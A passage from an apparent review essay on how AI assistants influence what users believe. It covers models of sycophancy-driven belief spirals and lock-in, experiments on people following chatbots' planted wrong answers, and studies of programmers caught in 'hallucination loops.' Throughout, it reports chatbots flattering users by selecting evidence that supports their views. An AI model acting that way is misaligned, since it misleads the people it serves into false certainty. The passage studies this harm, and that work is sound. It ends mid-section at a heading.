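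Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates and counted how often the user became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent and happened in half of conversations at 100 per cent.

To become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, the user needs twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones, and an impartial chatbot would produce that many less than 1 per cent of the time. With a sycophantic chatbot, each misleading report makes another more likely. If half the replies are sycophantic, the first report has a 45 per cent chance of supporting the falsehood. After two misleading reports, she is 69 per cent sure of it and so states it more often, which raises the chance that the next report supports it to 55 per cent. By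 the time she is 99 per cent sure, that chance is about 70 per cent. This happens even though the chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything. When Chandra and colleagues replaced the sycophantic replies with random inventions that didn't depend on the user's opinion, fewer conversations spiraled.

They then tried two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true reports helped, but it could still choose which truth to tell. In 64 per cent of rounds, at least one of its two pieces of evidence pointed to the wrong answer. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and letting her estimate how often, helped much more, but she still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10 and 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, she could easily detect the sycophancy. She found selective truths harder to detect than inventions.

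How far this applies to "ideal Bayesians" depends on what counts as ideal. The first user calculates perfectly but is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its reports. The warned user is closer to ideal, and her risk is small. Bayes' rule implies that, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, she can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 per cent of conversations. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a slight increase in a rare outcome matters when so many people use chatbots.

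The realistic sycophancy rate is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 per cent, based on an earlier test of leading models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites the same test and notes that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often an assistant selects evidence to please someone.

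Batista and Griffiths reach a related result with a chatbot that offers examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than seeking out the strongest support for it. They prove that each user grows surer of the hypothesis she named, while the average belief across many users does not change. If 100 users each think a claim 60 per cent likely, about 60 should end up sure of it and about 40 sure of the opposite. A study that reported only the average shift in belief would show no effect.

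### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a slower loop that runs through training. Users absorb some of a model's views, developers train the next model on what those users write, and the new model passes the views on to more users. The hypothesis is that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief.

In the mathematical version, everyone is estimating an unknown number. Each user takes a fresh, imprecise measurement at every step. An AI adviser pools the users' estimates and broadcasts the result. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each user's estimate and λ₂ the weight each user gives the adviser's, where 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. With N participants including the adviser, beliefs lock in when:

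(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The cause is again double counting. Each user treats the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own. Each round trip between the users and the adviser multiplies the weight of old opinions by the quantity on the left. If that quantity is 1.1, fifty round trips multiply the weight of old opinions by about 117, while the weight of the measurements grows only by a fixed amount per step, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing. If the quantity is below 1, the influence of old opinions fades and everyone converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

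The theorem implies only that the estimates settle somewhere other than the exact truth. They could settle very close to it, particularly if many users' early errors cancel out. With one user and one adviser, the condition for lock-in becomes λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so the pair avoids lock-in if each discounts the other even slightly. The lone user in the spiraling model has no such protection, partly because she never takes a measurement of her own.

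The evidence for lock-in outside the mathematical models is thin. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people converged near one extreme on every topic, but this only shows how a language model simulates people. They also measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages in the WildChat conversations. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When they followed heavy users individually, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six diversity measures but statistically significant on only two. People may also raise a narrower range of topics without changing their beliefs about any of them.

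### Frameworks of long-term drift

Other accounts of repeated conversation use no equations. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026), which offers no data, describes a form of model drift in which an assistant's replies depend less and less on the user's latest message and more on their shared history. In Yao's example, a user keeps saying that she is too tired to write a report. The assistant has inferred from earlier chats that she fears losing her job, so it treats her refusal as a need for an easier way to write the report, and eventually she gives in. Each inference stays in the conversation and shapes the next one, while the user feels increasingly understood.

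Yao treats the simulation by Chandra and colleagues as a lower limit on real drift, because it leaves out emotion, unclear goals and social needs. But it also leaves out things that could hold a user back, so real drift could be smaller. (The simulated chatbot follows the same rule in every round, so it doesn't show model drift at all.)

### Users who discount, look elsewhere or stop

Discounting the replies puts a limit on the founder's confidence only if the discount grows with repetition. If she counts every reply at half strength, five replies raise her confidence to 73 per cent instead of 88, but enough further replies will still make her almost certain. If she gives each reply half the weight of the one before, her confidence will never pass 69 per cent.

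People may also fail to update at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people rated an AI's accuracy after learning, trial by trial, whether its answer was right. The rating didn't change in 67.3 per cent of 7,200 trials. Some of those people may have changed their minds too slightly to report it, and a belief about an AI's accuracy is different from a belief about vaccines. Still, if a user updated on only a third of replies, they would need about 36 supportive reports to reach near-certainty instead of twelve, which would slow the spiral but not change its direction.

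Outside sources can have a larger effect than this, and in the founder's example one failed careful test cancels about seven supportive replies. A colleague's opinion could also help, unless the colleague has asked the same assistant. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that drift can spread this way through families and workplaces, even to people who never use AI, because one person's confidence lowers everyone's standards for checking.

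In the spiraling model, a user who stops before the twelfth round cannot become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. But leaving the assistant may not be enough if other people keep using it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people whose opinions may pass through an AI before others see them. When the model let both stubbornness and AI use vary as opinions moved, the group's average opinion still shifted toward the AI's bias, by an amount that depended on how the two varied.

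### Predictions that data can test

The spiraling model predicts that a user's confidence will escalate over a conversation with a sycophantic assistant. Logs of real conversations are a poor test by themselves, because users who feel contradicted may leave early, and confidence would then appear to escalate in longer conversations even if no individual user had become more confident. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning conversation lengths and asking users to rate their confidence after every turn.

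The best available chat logs provide some evidence that chatbots influence users, but they suggest a different mechanism from the one in the spiraling model. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had delusional episodes. Including the chatbot's influence on the user improved the fit substantially. A single chatbot message lost half its direct influence on the user in less than one turn, whereas evidence in a Bayesian model never fades. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The spiraling model omits this influence because its chatbot ignores what it said before. Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label the messages and could not observe beliefs directly. Most of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that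 chatbots had harmed them, so the results may not hold for ordinary users.

Regression results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) show that conversations with a standard chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite initial leanings by roughly a tenth, so escalation isn't inevitable. More sycophantic conversations had no clear effect on the gap.

The models also predict that independent feedback will reverse a mistaken belief. This prediction is easier to test because a researcher can supply the feedback. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to guess the rule behind a series of numbers. Confidence fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, and rose by 5.4 points among those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1.

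The timing of feedback should matter too. If the founder is 88 per cent sure, one failed careful test lowers her confidence to 30 per cent. After twelve supportive replies have made her 99 per cent sure, the same failure lowers it only to 88 per cent, and it will probably rise again if she keeps talking to a sycophantic assistant. An experiment could test this by giving some users the failed test result early and others late, then letting the conversation continue. Lock-in is much harder to test because its loop runs through successive models, and only their developers know which conversations were used to train them.

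## Experiments on questions with a checkable answer

Puzzles with one right answer are well suited to testing whether feedback corrects mistaken beliefs, because the researcher knows when the assistant is wrong and the participant could find out with a little work. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They report 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, although the samples they list add up to 1,375.

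### A chatbot that is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave adapted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist an answer that comes quickly to mind. Stupple and colleagues (2017) describe its best-known item. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The mistake is easy to check by adding the two prices, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. Participants saw reworded items, so remembering the famous answer wouldn't have helped them much.

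In a university laboratory, 121 people in Study 1 worked alone, while 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Using it was optional, and people consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

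People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right on questions where it gave right answers and 31.5 per cent on questions where it gave wrong ones. Both figures for the chatbot group include questions on which people never opened the chat.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps judging the result. But their measure doesn't capture scrutiny. Across the three studies, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer submitted it 73.2 per cent of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as a surrender. The count includes people who thought hard and found the explanation convincing, as well as people who would have said 10 cents without the chatbot.

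Many people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would probably have made the same errors unaided, since more than half of the unaided answers were wrong and the chatbot made errors that people tend to make by themselves. Participants gave no first answer, so the follow rate can't exclude these people, but the accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those questions. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open the chat, it reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). Without it, the same people would have got about 46 right, assuming they were as good at the puzzles as the unaided group. By this estimate, the chatbot's errors overturned about six in ten of the answers that people would otherwise have got right. That is less than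 the follow rate of eight in ten suggests, but still a lot of overreliance for puzzles where the errors are so tempting and easy to expose.

People who said they trusted AI followed its wrong answers more often, and those who did well on a two-minute reasoning test followed them less often.

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, and confidence didn't fall significantly among people whose chatbot had made more errors. This suggests that many of them believed the answers they submitted. But participants rated their confidence in the test as a whole, and Shaw and Nave didn't question them again days later. Accepting an answer to a short puzzle may not leave a lasting belief, since few people have any use for the answer afterwards.

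A chatbot that gets half of these puzzles wrong is also unusually inaccurate. Even so, people with access to it averaged about 51 per cent correct, slightly better than people working alone, because its right answers helped more than its planted errors hurt. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that reasons better can be sensible. The rate at which people followed wrong answers therefore measures only how vulnerable they are when an assistant makes a mistake. How often assistants harm their users also depends on how often they make mistakes.

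### Rewards and marks in Study 3

Shaw and Nave's Study 3 comes closest to testing whether a check on users' answers limits how much a chatbot shifts their reasoning. They recruited 450 people online. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had answered correctly. The other 212 received no reward or feedback. Everyone could consult the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which served as an unaided baseline.

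| Result in Study 3 | Without rewards or feedback (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the unaided puzzle | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Followed the chatbot's right answers | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Followed the chatbot's wrong answers | 80.0 | 57.7 |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

People given rewards and feedback overruled 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of every answer. They followed right answers more often than wrong ones by about 35 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the control group.

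Participants who received rewards and feedback still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. They scored about 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, compared with about 12 points lower in the control group. Each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm a wrong chatbot did to accuracy.

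One explanation is that participants mainly worked harder on the puzzles. Their unaided accuracy rose by 22 points, about as much as the rate at which they overruled the chatbot. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject an answer of 10 cents even if she trusts the chatbot. Participants could learn from feedback that the puzzles contained traps and that the chatbot was often wrong, but not which of its next answers would be wrong, because the errors came at random.

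Feedback in Study 3 also came after people had submitted their final answers, so it could help them only with later puzzles. By contrast, when the founder of the booking company reruns her code, she can see it fail and fix it before she relies on it. Participants rated their confidence before seeing the feedback on each answer, and their confidence was no lower on questions where the chatbot was wrong. A check that people can use before they commit to an answer might protect them better.

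### Feedback and rewards separately

In Study 3, the same people received both rewards and feedback, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Other experiments have used only one of the two.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, described earlier, people learned the right answer after every conversation but got no reward for accuracy. Of those whose assistant had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, 61 per cent still accepted its last answer. When the researchers repeated the experiment without feedback, 89 per cent did, almost the same as the 90 per cent who accepted the last answer of an assistant that had always been right.

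The two experiments took place at different times, so a third randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong option. The table shows how many people it talked out of their correct answer.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (%) | Without feedback (%) |
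|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67 | 38 |
| Always wrong | 21 | 48 |

Feedback helped people resist an assistant with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. Among people who had seen the assistant proved right four times, 67 per cent gave up a correct answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who never saw the results. The good record is closer to everyday use, where assistants are right much more often than those with bad records were. The result fits the less hopeful expectation about checking, that people who see an assistant succeed become more willing to accept an answer they haven't checked.

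Jones and colleagues argue that trust starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up from a low level. In their fourth experiment, AI assistants won 83 per cent of first disagreements, before they had any record. Those that went on to build a perfect record won 90 per cent of final disagreements, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the assistants argued for the truth more often in the first conversations, which made persuasion easier. An exploratory comparison that corrected for this found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent, but another version of the analysis was inconclusive. A good record probably increases trust, but it is unclear by how much.

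Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested rewards without feedback. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The AI advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

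These stakes reduced requests for the AI's advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised accuracy from 10 to 17 per cent, still well below the 28 per cent that people without the AI achieved with no money at stake. With money at stake, average confidence was 74 out of 100 among people with the AI and 38 among those without it. In another experiment, people were reminded of the stakes before every question. Those who could consult the AI still declined only 8 per cent of the questions, while those who couldn't declined 41 per cent.

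Rewards alone therefore seem to have had a smaller effect than feedback alone, but the questions were very different. The researchers knew the colour of the uniform, but participants who couldn't remember it had no way to work it out. They could only guess, decline to answer or trust the AI. In the bat-and-ball problem, extra effort can produce the right answer.

### When checking is worth the effort

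The cost-of-verification account offers an explanation for why the effects of rewards and feedback might differ. People check an answer when checking is cheap compared with what they could lose by being wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes the user as choosing among three actions: solving the problem alone, accepting the AI's answer, or using the AI and paying the cost of verifying what it gives. A simple rule for choosing between accepting and verifying is to check when:

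q × d × L > c

Here q is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal and correct the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the burden of checking, including time and effort.

In Study 3, an error cost a participant 20 cents, ignoring the lottery. A perfect check was therefore worth only 1 cent to a participant who thought the chatbot was wrong once in twenty answers, but 10 cents to one who had learned from feedback that it was wrong half the time. Without the reward, a check had no monetary value, however often the chatbot was wrong. Under this rule, the combined effect of rewards and feedback could be larger than the sum of their separate effects. The rule also fits the film experiment, where higher stakes could have little effect because d was close to zero.

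Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account with systems that gave a prediction and an explanation. Overreliance fell when the researchers paid a larger bonus for doing the task properly and rose when they made the explanations harder to understand. People also gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

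If this account is right, people under time pressure should follow more wrong answers, because a deadline makes checking harder. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, which had 485 participants, some people had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed 72.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, slightly less than the 74.6 per cent among those without a deadline. In an analysis of all three studies, however, people under time pressure were more likely to follow a wrong answer than to replace it with the right one (p = 0.044). Much of the change came from people who rejected the wrong answer but then failed to find the right one. The deadline seems to have reduced people's ability to correct errors more than their willingness to reject them.

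A user's own knowledge can also make checking easier. The first conversations in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments concerned questions people had felt sure about. In those conversations, the assistant won 84 per cent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. On the last questions, where people were much less sure, the assistant did no better when it argued for the truth. People often consult an assistant about things they don't know, so they may not catch its errors by themselves.

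Giving people a way to check answers doesn't ensure that they use it well. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87 per cent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still accepted wrong answers without checking them because they trusted the chatbot. In terms of the rule, their estimate of q was too low. Follow rates alone don't measure how often this happens. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they focused on scepticism, verification or reliance. These can vary separately, since a participant may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it badly and accept it anyway. Shaw and Nave measured which answers participants accepted, but not whether they had added up the prices.

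Shaw and Nave cite a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore as evidence that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks. If people think machines are especially good at questions with objective answers, they may check least where checking is easiest, which is the opposite of what the effort of checking alone would predict. In the rule above, making a task more objective would lower both the effort of checking (c) and the user's estimate of the risk of error (q), so checking could become more or less common, depending on which changed more.

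In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 won agreement in 83 per cent of conversations about questions with objective answers, and human advisers did so in 65 per cent. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had. About half of those with a human adviser thought they had an AI, and this belief made no clear difference to whether the adviser persuaded them. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'. The AI's advantage may therefore have come more from its arguments than from any belief that machines are good at such questions. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42 per cent of people on the last question, while a bare statement of the AI's answer persuaded only 17 per cent.

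Neither finding shows which effect is stronger. Testing that would require varying how objective a task seemed while keeping the answers equally hard to check. Wu and colleagues came closer by comparing fact-checking and opinion tasks, but the two tasks also had different rewards.

### Trust that carries over

Trust gained on a task where people can check the answers well may also affect how they use an assistant on other tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this with 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Each person did ten trials of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures, in one of six random orders. The same simulated assistant helped with all three tasks, and its scripted answers were right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

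On each trial, people chose whether to answer by themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Their estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. An extra 10 points on the last estimate for one task predicted an extra 3 points on the first estimate for the next in the main analysis, and about 4 in a simpler one.

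Someone who finishes another task believing the AI is right 90 per cent of the time would start the grammar task with about 12 points more trust in the AI than someone who believes it is right 50 per cent of the time. The AI actually gets 70 per cent of the grammar questions wrong.

Temperament could explain part of this pattern, since people who generally trusted automation gave higher first estimates across the tasks. But when Biswas and colleagues left participants' earlier ratings out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted participants' first estimate on the next. Because the order was random, temperament is unlikely to explain that result. Experience on one task seems to have changed what people expected on the next.

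Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. This may be too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks and skill at one is often some evidence of skill at another. Carry-over was misleading here because the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy separately for each task. Carry-over can also make people too cautious. Someone who has just watched the AI fail at grammar may avoid its help with pictures, where it is usually right.

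The effect on people's choices was probably modest. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate. Given the strength of that relationship, an extra 12 points of trust would raise a 50 per cent chance of using the AI's answer to about 55 per cent.

Feedback moved people's estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Suppose someone begins the grammar task with an estimate of 70 per cent, held as firmly as if she had already seen five answers. She then sees ten more answers, of which three are right. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to 43 per cent. If it moves only half that distance, it falls to about 57 per cent, still nearly twice the AI's true accuracy.

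Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after every trial on every task. The founder gets no such answer about her friend, so she might never correct any trust she carries over from coding. Repeated use alone might not correct it either, since in Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, people were about as easy to persuade in later conversations as in the first, even when the assistant was wrong every time.

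## Studies of programmers coding and troubleshooting

Programmers, unlike the people in the puzzle experiments, can usually check an answer before committing to it, so wrong advice should harm them less. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers up to two hours to repair nine faulty pieces of code, with an unusually strong way to check their answers. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the other 15 worked without AI.

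All participants could check a repair at any time with a program prover, software that works out mathematically whether code meets a written specification. A successful proof covers every input the specification allows, while an ordinary test covers only the few inputs it runs. The prover was independent of the chatbot, so participants didn't have to rely on the chatbot to judge whether a repair was correct.

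People with the model solved fewer tasks than people without it. Their lowest, median and highest totals were all lower, and none of them solved the hardest task. They also submitted more incorrect repairs, but participants had to submit their work whether or not it passed, so they may not have believed those repairs were correct. Inexperienced programmers did better with the model than without it, while experienced ones did somewhat worse.

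These comparisons are weak evidence. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 29 volunteers, but four in the AI group never turned up, and the sample was too small for detailed statistics. GPT-4o mini is also much weaker than the models programmers use in 2026, which would probably solve most of these exercises. The screen recordings are more useful than the scores because they show what people did when a repair failed.

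In some sessions, participants got stuck in what Huang and colleagues call a "hallucination loop". The model suggested a wrong repair, the participant tried it, the prover rejected it, and the participant kept trying to make it work. This typically happened on the two hardest tasks, and people usually still didn't understand the fault after several rounds. Half of the participants who had the model never pasted any of its code, and pasted code ended up in a final version only once. A study that counted accepted code would therefore have found almost no reliance on the model, even though some people lost a lot of time following its advice.

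### How a wrong diagnosis survives a failed test

The hardest task involved a routine that should find the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list. Suppose the booking company founder's code for finding the first appointment at a given time has the same fault. The code should check the middle entry in the day's list, discard the half that can't contain the time she wants, and repeat. But when that time is earlier than the middle entry, the code doesn't discard the later half, so it searches the same part of the list forever.

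Her page freezes when someone looks up a morning appointment. She describes this to her assistant, which attributes the freeze to the condition that tells the search when to stop. She changes the condition as it suggests, but the page still freezes. When she reports this, the assistant says the condition must also allow for two appointments at the same time. She makes that change, and the page freezes again. The assistant then suggests that the condition should cover empty lists, but that doesn't help either.

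Each failed test correctly shows that a repair is bad, but it rules out only that way of repairing the stopping condition, so the programmer can go on believing that the stopping condition is at fault. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent sure of this diagnosis and expects a repair to work 30 per cent of the time if the diagnosis is right. A failure is 70 per cent likely if the diagnosis is right and certain if it is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7. After three failures, she should still be 58 per cent sure.

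Her confidence may not fall at all if she treats each new explanation as independent support for the diagnosis. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier for a supportive reply, each round would multiply her odds by 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05. After three failed repairs she would be 82 per cent sure, slightly more than when she started.

To get out of the loop, she has to test the diagnosis itself. She could make the code print the part of the list it is searching at each step. If only the stopping condition were wrong, that part would shrink until almost nothing was left. Instead it stays the same length, so the fault must be in the step that should shorten it.

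Huang and colleagues saw some participants prolong these loops by submitting small variations on a failed repair without working out why it had failed. These attempts provide even less evidence about the diagnosis, because if one version fails, its near-copies probably will too. The model also prolonged the loops by listing good and bad suggestions together without indicating which were more likely to work. On the hardest task, one participant received a list that included the right repair, tried the suggestions one by one, and gave up before reaching it.

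Programmers working without AI don't always test their diagnoses either. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, watched 12 professionals work on 17 debugging tasks, leaving out sessions in which AI did most of the debugging. The developers often proposed explanations too vague to test, then refined them as they learned more. But they gathered a lot of evidence. They read code line by line in 16 of the 17 tasks, and some also asked colleagues or studied the code's change history. An assistant can offer a definite cause before the programmer has gathered any evidence, which may make her less likely to look for it.

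### Leading the assistant and being led by it

Programmers differ in how much they let the assistant direct the search for a fault. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students with a basic knowledge of machine learning an hour to repair a program that predicts who has a high income, with free use of ChatGPT. The researchers had planted three problems in the program, including a failure to shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

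Students led the model when they had their own plan and asked specific questions to carry it out, such as which settings matter most for this type of program. The model led when students asked open-ended questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and followed its suggestions. Students relied too heavily on the model more often when it led, and ignored its good advice more often when they led. Four of the five best performers led in at least half of their turns.

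Checking was harder here than in the prover study because the program ran even when its predictions were poor, and the students didn't know how good the predictions could get. Bo and colleagues scored the predictions from 0 to 1 on data the students hadn't seen. The original faulty program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse.

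Programmers who lead the chat may do better mainly because they know more, rather than because leading itself protects them. Scores on a short machine learning quiz correlated with the final results at 0.93, although eight people are too few for a reliable estimate. Someone who knows the likely faults can plan better questions and recognise bad answers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, experienced programmers sent the model an average of 4.9 messages, while inexperienced ones sent 25. To find out whether leading helps by itself, researchers could ask randomly chosen novices to write down their own diagnosis before opening the chat.

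When users lead the exchange, the assistant may also confirm their mistaken assumptions. Bo and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT for code to standardise the data, a step this type of program doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied the code. In the prover study, some participants included their own theory in the question, for example by telling the model that the specification was at fault, and this misled the model.

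### Changes of purpose during a conversation

In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) followed computer science students through a four-month web project in the winter of 2023–24. The students used GPT-4 chat tools and had to state an intention, such as debugging or writing code, before each conversation. Two of the researchers later compared these intentions with the messages in 135 conversations. Only 38.5 per cent of the conversations kept to the stated intention throughout. When students departed from it, they usually did so right after the model's first answer.

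| Stated intention | Conversations | First message didn't match (%) | At least one message didn't match (%) | More than half didn't match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 37 | 11 | 49 | 11 |
| Questions about a programming language | 28 | 14 | 46 | 25 |
| Writing code | 52 | 37 | 75 | 46 |

Debugging conversations strayed least on two of the three measures. On the third, whether a conversation contained any stray message, language questions scored marginally lower. In this study an intention is a type of activity, not a belief, so a student who asks for code and then asks what it means has changed intention but may hold the same views as before. Wittig and colleagues suggest that beginners often don't know what they want from the model when they start, and that finding a fault may take more messages than other tasks.

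A persistent fault may also keep the conversation on one subject, but staying on that subject doesn't show that the student is thinking well about the fault. The founder's three rounds on the stopping condition would count as perfectly consistent debugging because every message was about the frozen page.

### Who diagnoses and who validates

Records of everyday programming show how much of the work developers hand over to AI assistants. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used assistants inside their code editors. The developers had stored these chats alongside their code in public repositories, mostly for small personal projects. A language model sorted the 74,998 messages by what the developer was trying to do, and its labels matched human judges' labels reasonably well.

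Developers reported a failure in 24 per cent of messages. They usually described a symptom, such as a table that didn't update until they refreshed the page, or pasted an error log. They rarely named a cause in the code, so the assistant did most of the diagnosis. By contrast, the professionals in Li and Coblenz's study spent most of their debugging time working out how the code behaved.

Among sessions with at least four messages, about a fifth centred on failures. These typically began when a change to the code had an unexpected effect. Over these sessions, reports of failure grew from 44 to 60 per cent of messages, while requests to write or change code fell from 32 to 20 per cent. The pattern resembles a hallucination loop, but the logs don't show whether the assistant's diagnosis was wrong. Some faults take many steps to repair even when the diagnosis is correct.

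When a developer reported that a repair had failed, their next message in the same session was about five times as likely as usual to report a failed repair. At the start of their next session, such a report was only 1.2 times as likely as usual. Tang and colleagues think that developers open a new chat to clear old context while continuing the same task. This could help end a loop of failed repairs, because the earlier diagnosis would no longer be in the assistant's context unless the developer typed it in again. But the drop may only mean that developers don't mention earlier attempts when they open a new chat.

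Only 4 per cent of messages asked the assistant to validate something, either by reviewing code or by examining what happened when it ran. But developers could also run their programs without mentioning it in the chat, and their many descriptions of symptoms suggest that they often did. They therefore still checked for themselves whether the program visibly did what they wanted.

That check misses faults they can't see. Tang and colleagues worry that when an assistant diagnoses faults, explains the code and validates the repairs, no one else may check its work. They didn't measure how often this leads to errors, but it could if, for example, the founder's assistant writes code that wrongly treats all her clinics as being in the same time zone. Any tests it writes will probably rely on the same assumption and pass, and she may mistake these weak tests for careful ones.

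Written plans don't necessarily solve this problem. Some developers asked the assistant to write a planning document and later to check code against one. If the plan misstates what the developer wanted, the code can match it exactly and still be wrong. The founder would get a more independent check by working out the correct times for a few real bookings from different time zones herself before running the code.

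### Choices that tests don't settle

Many technical decisions have several options that would all pass the same tests. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers asked for planning help or advice on matters such as architecture (how a program's main parts fit together) in 7.8 per cent of messages, nearly twice the share in which they asked for validation. The counts show that developers want this advice, but not how often they took it or what they would have chosen without it.

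Suppose the founder asks which of two libraries, or packages of ready-made code, she should use for calendars. Her tests pass with either one. The differences may appear only two years later, when one library stops receiving updates or proves hard to extend. If the assistant has a latent bias toward one of them, her tests won't reveal it. The same is true of programming languages and architectures, which become harder to change as the program grows. By the time she has good evidence about the choice, switching may take a great deal of work.

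Generated code can also create problems for the people who maintain it. One professional in Li and Coblenz's study failed to get a fix from an AI and repaired the fault by hand. The developer said the team didn't really know how to handle a text format in the project because AI had generated the code. Testing whether the code works wouldn't have revealed this gap in the team's knowledge.

Unlike design choices, security questions often have a right answer, though ordinary tests don't check for it. The closest evidence of a mistaken belief here is the false confidence in insecure code that Perry and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier. Researchers could still measure an assistant's influence on design choices by having it argue for one of two workable designs, chosen at random, and comparing developers' ratings of both designs before and after.

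All of these studies concern software, and their results may not carry over to a broken boiler or a faulty home network. A failed boiler repair can mean paying for a part or an engineer's visit, so people can't afford many attempts. Unlike the founder's page, which froze every time, some faults also come and go by themselves, so a user may credit whatever she tried last and accept a wrong diagnosis.

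### Misjudging how much the assistant helps

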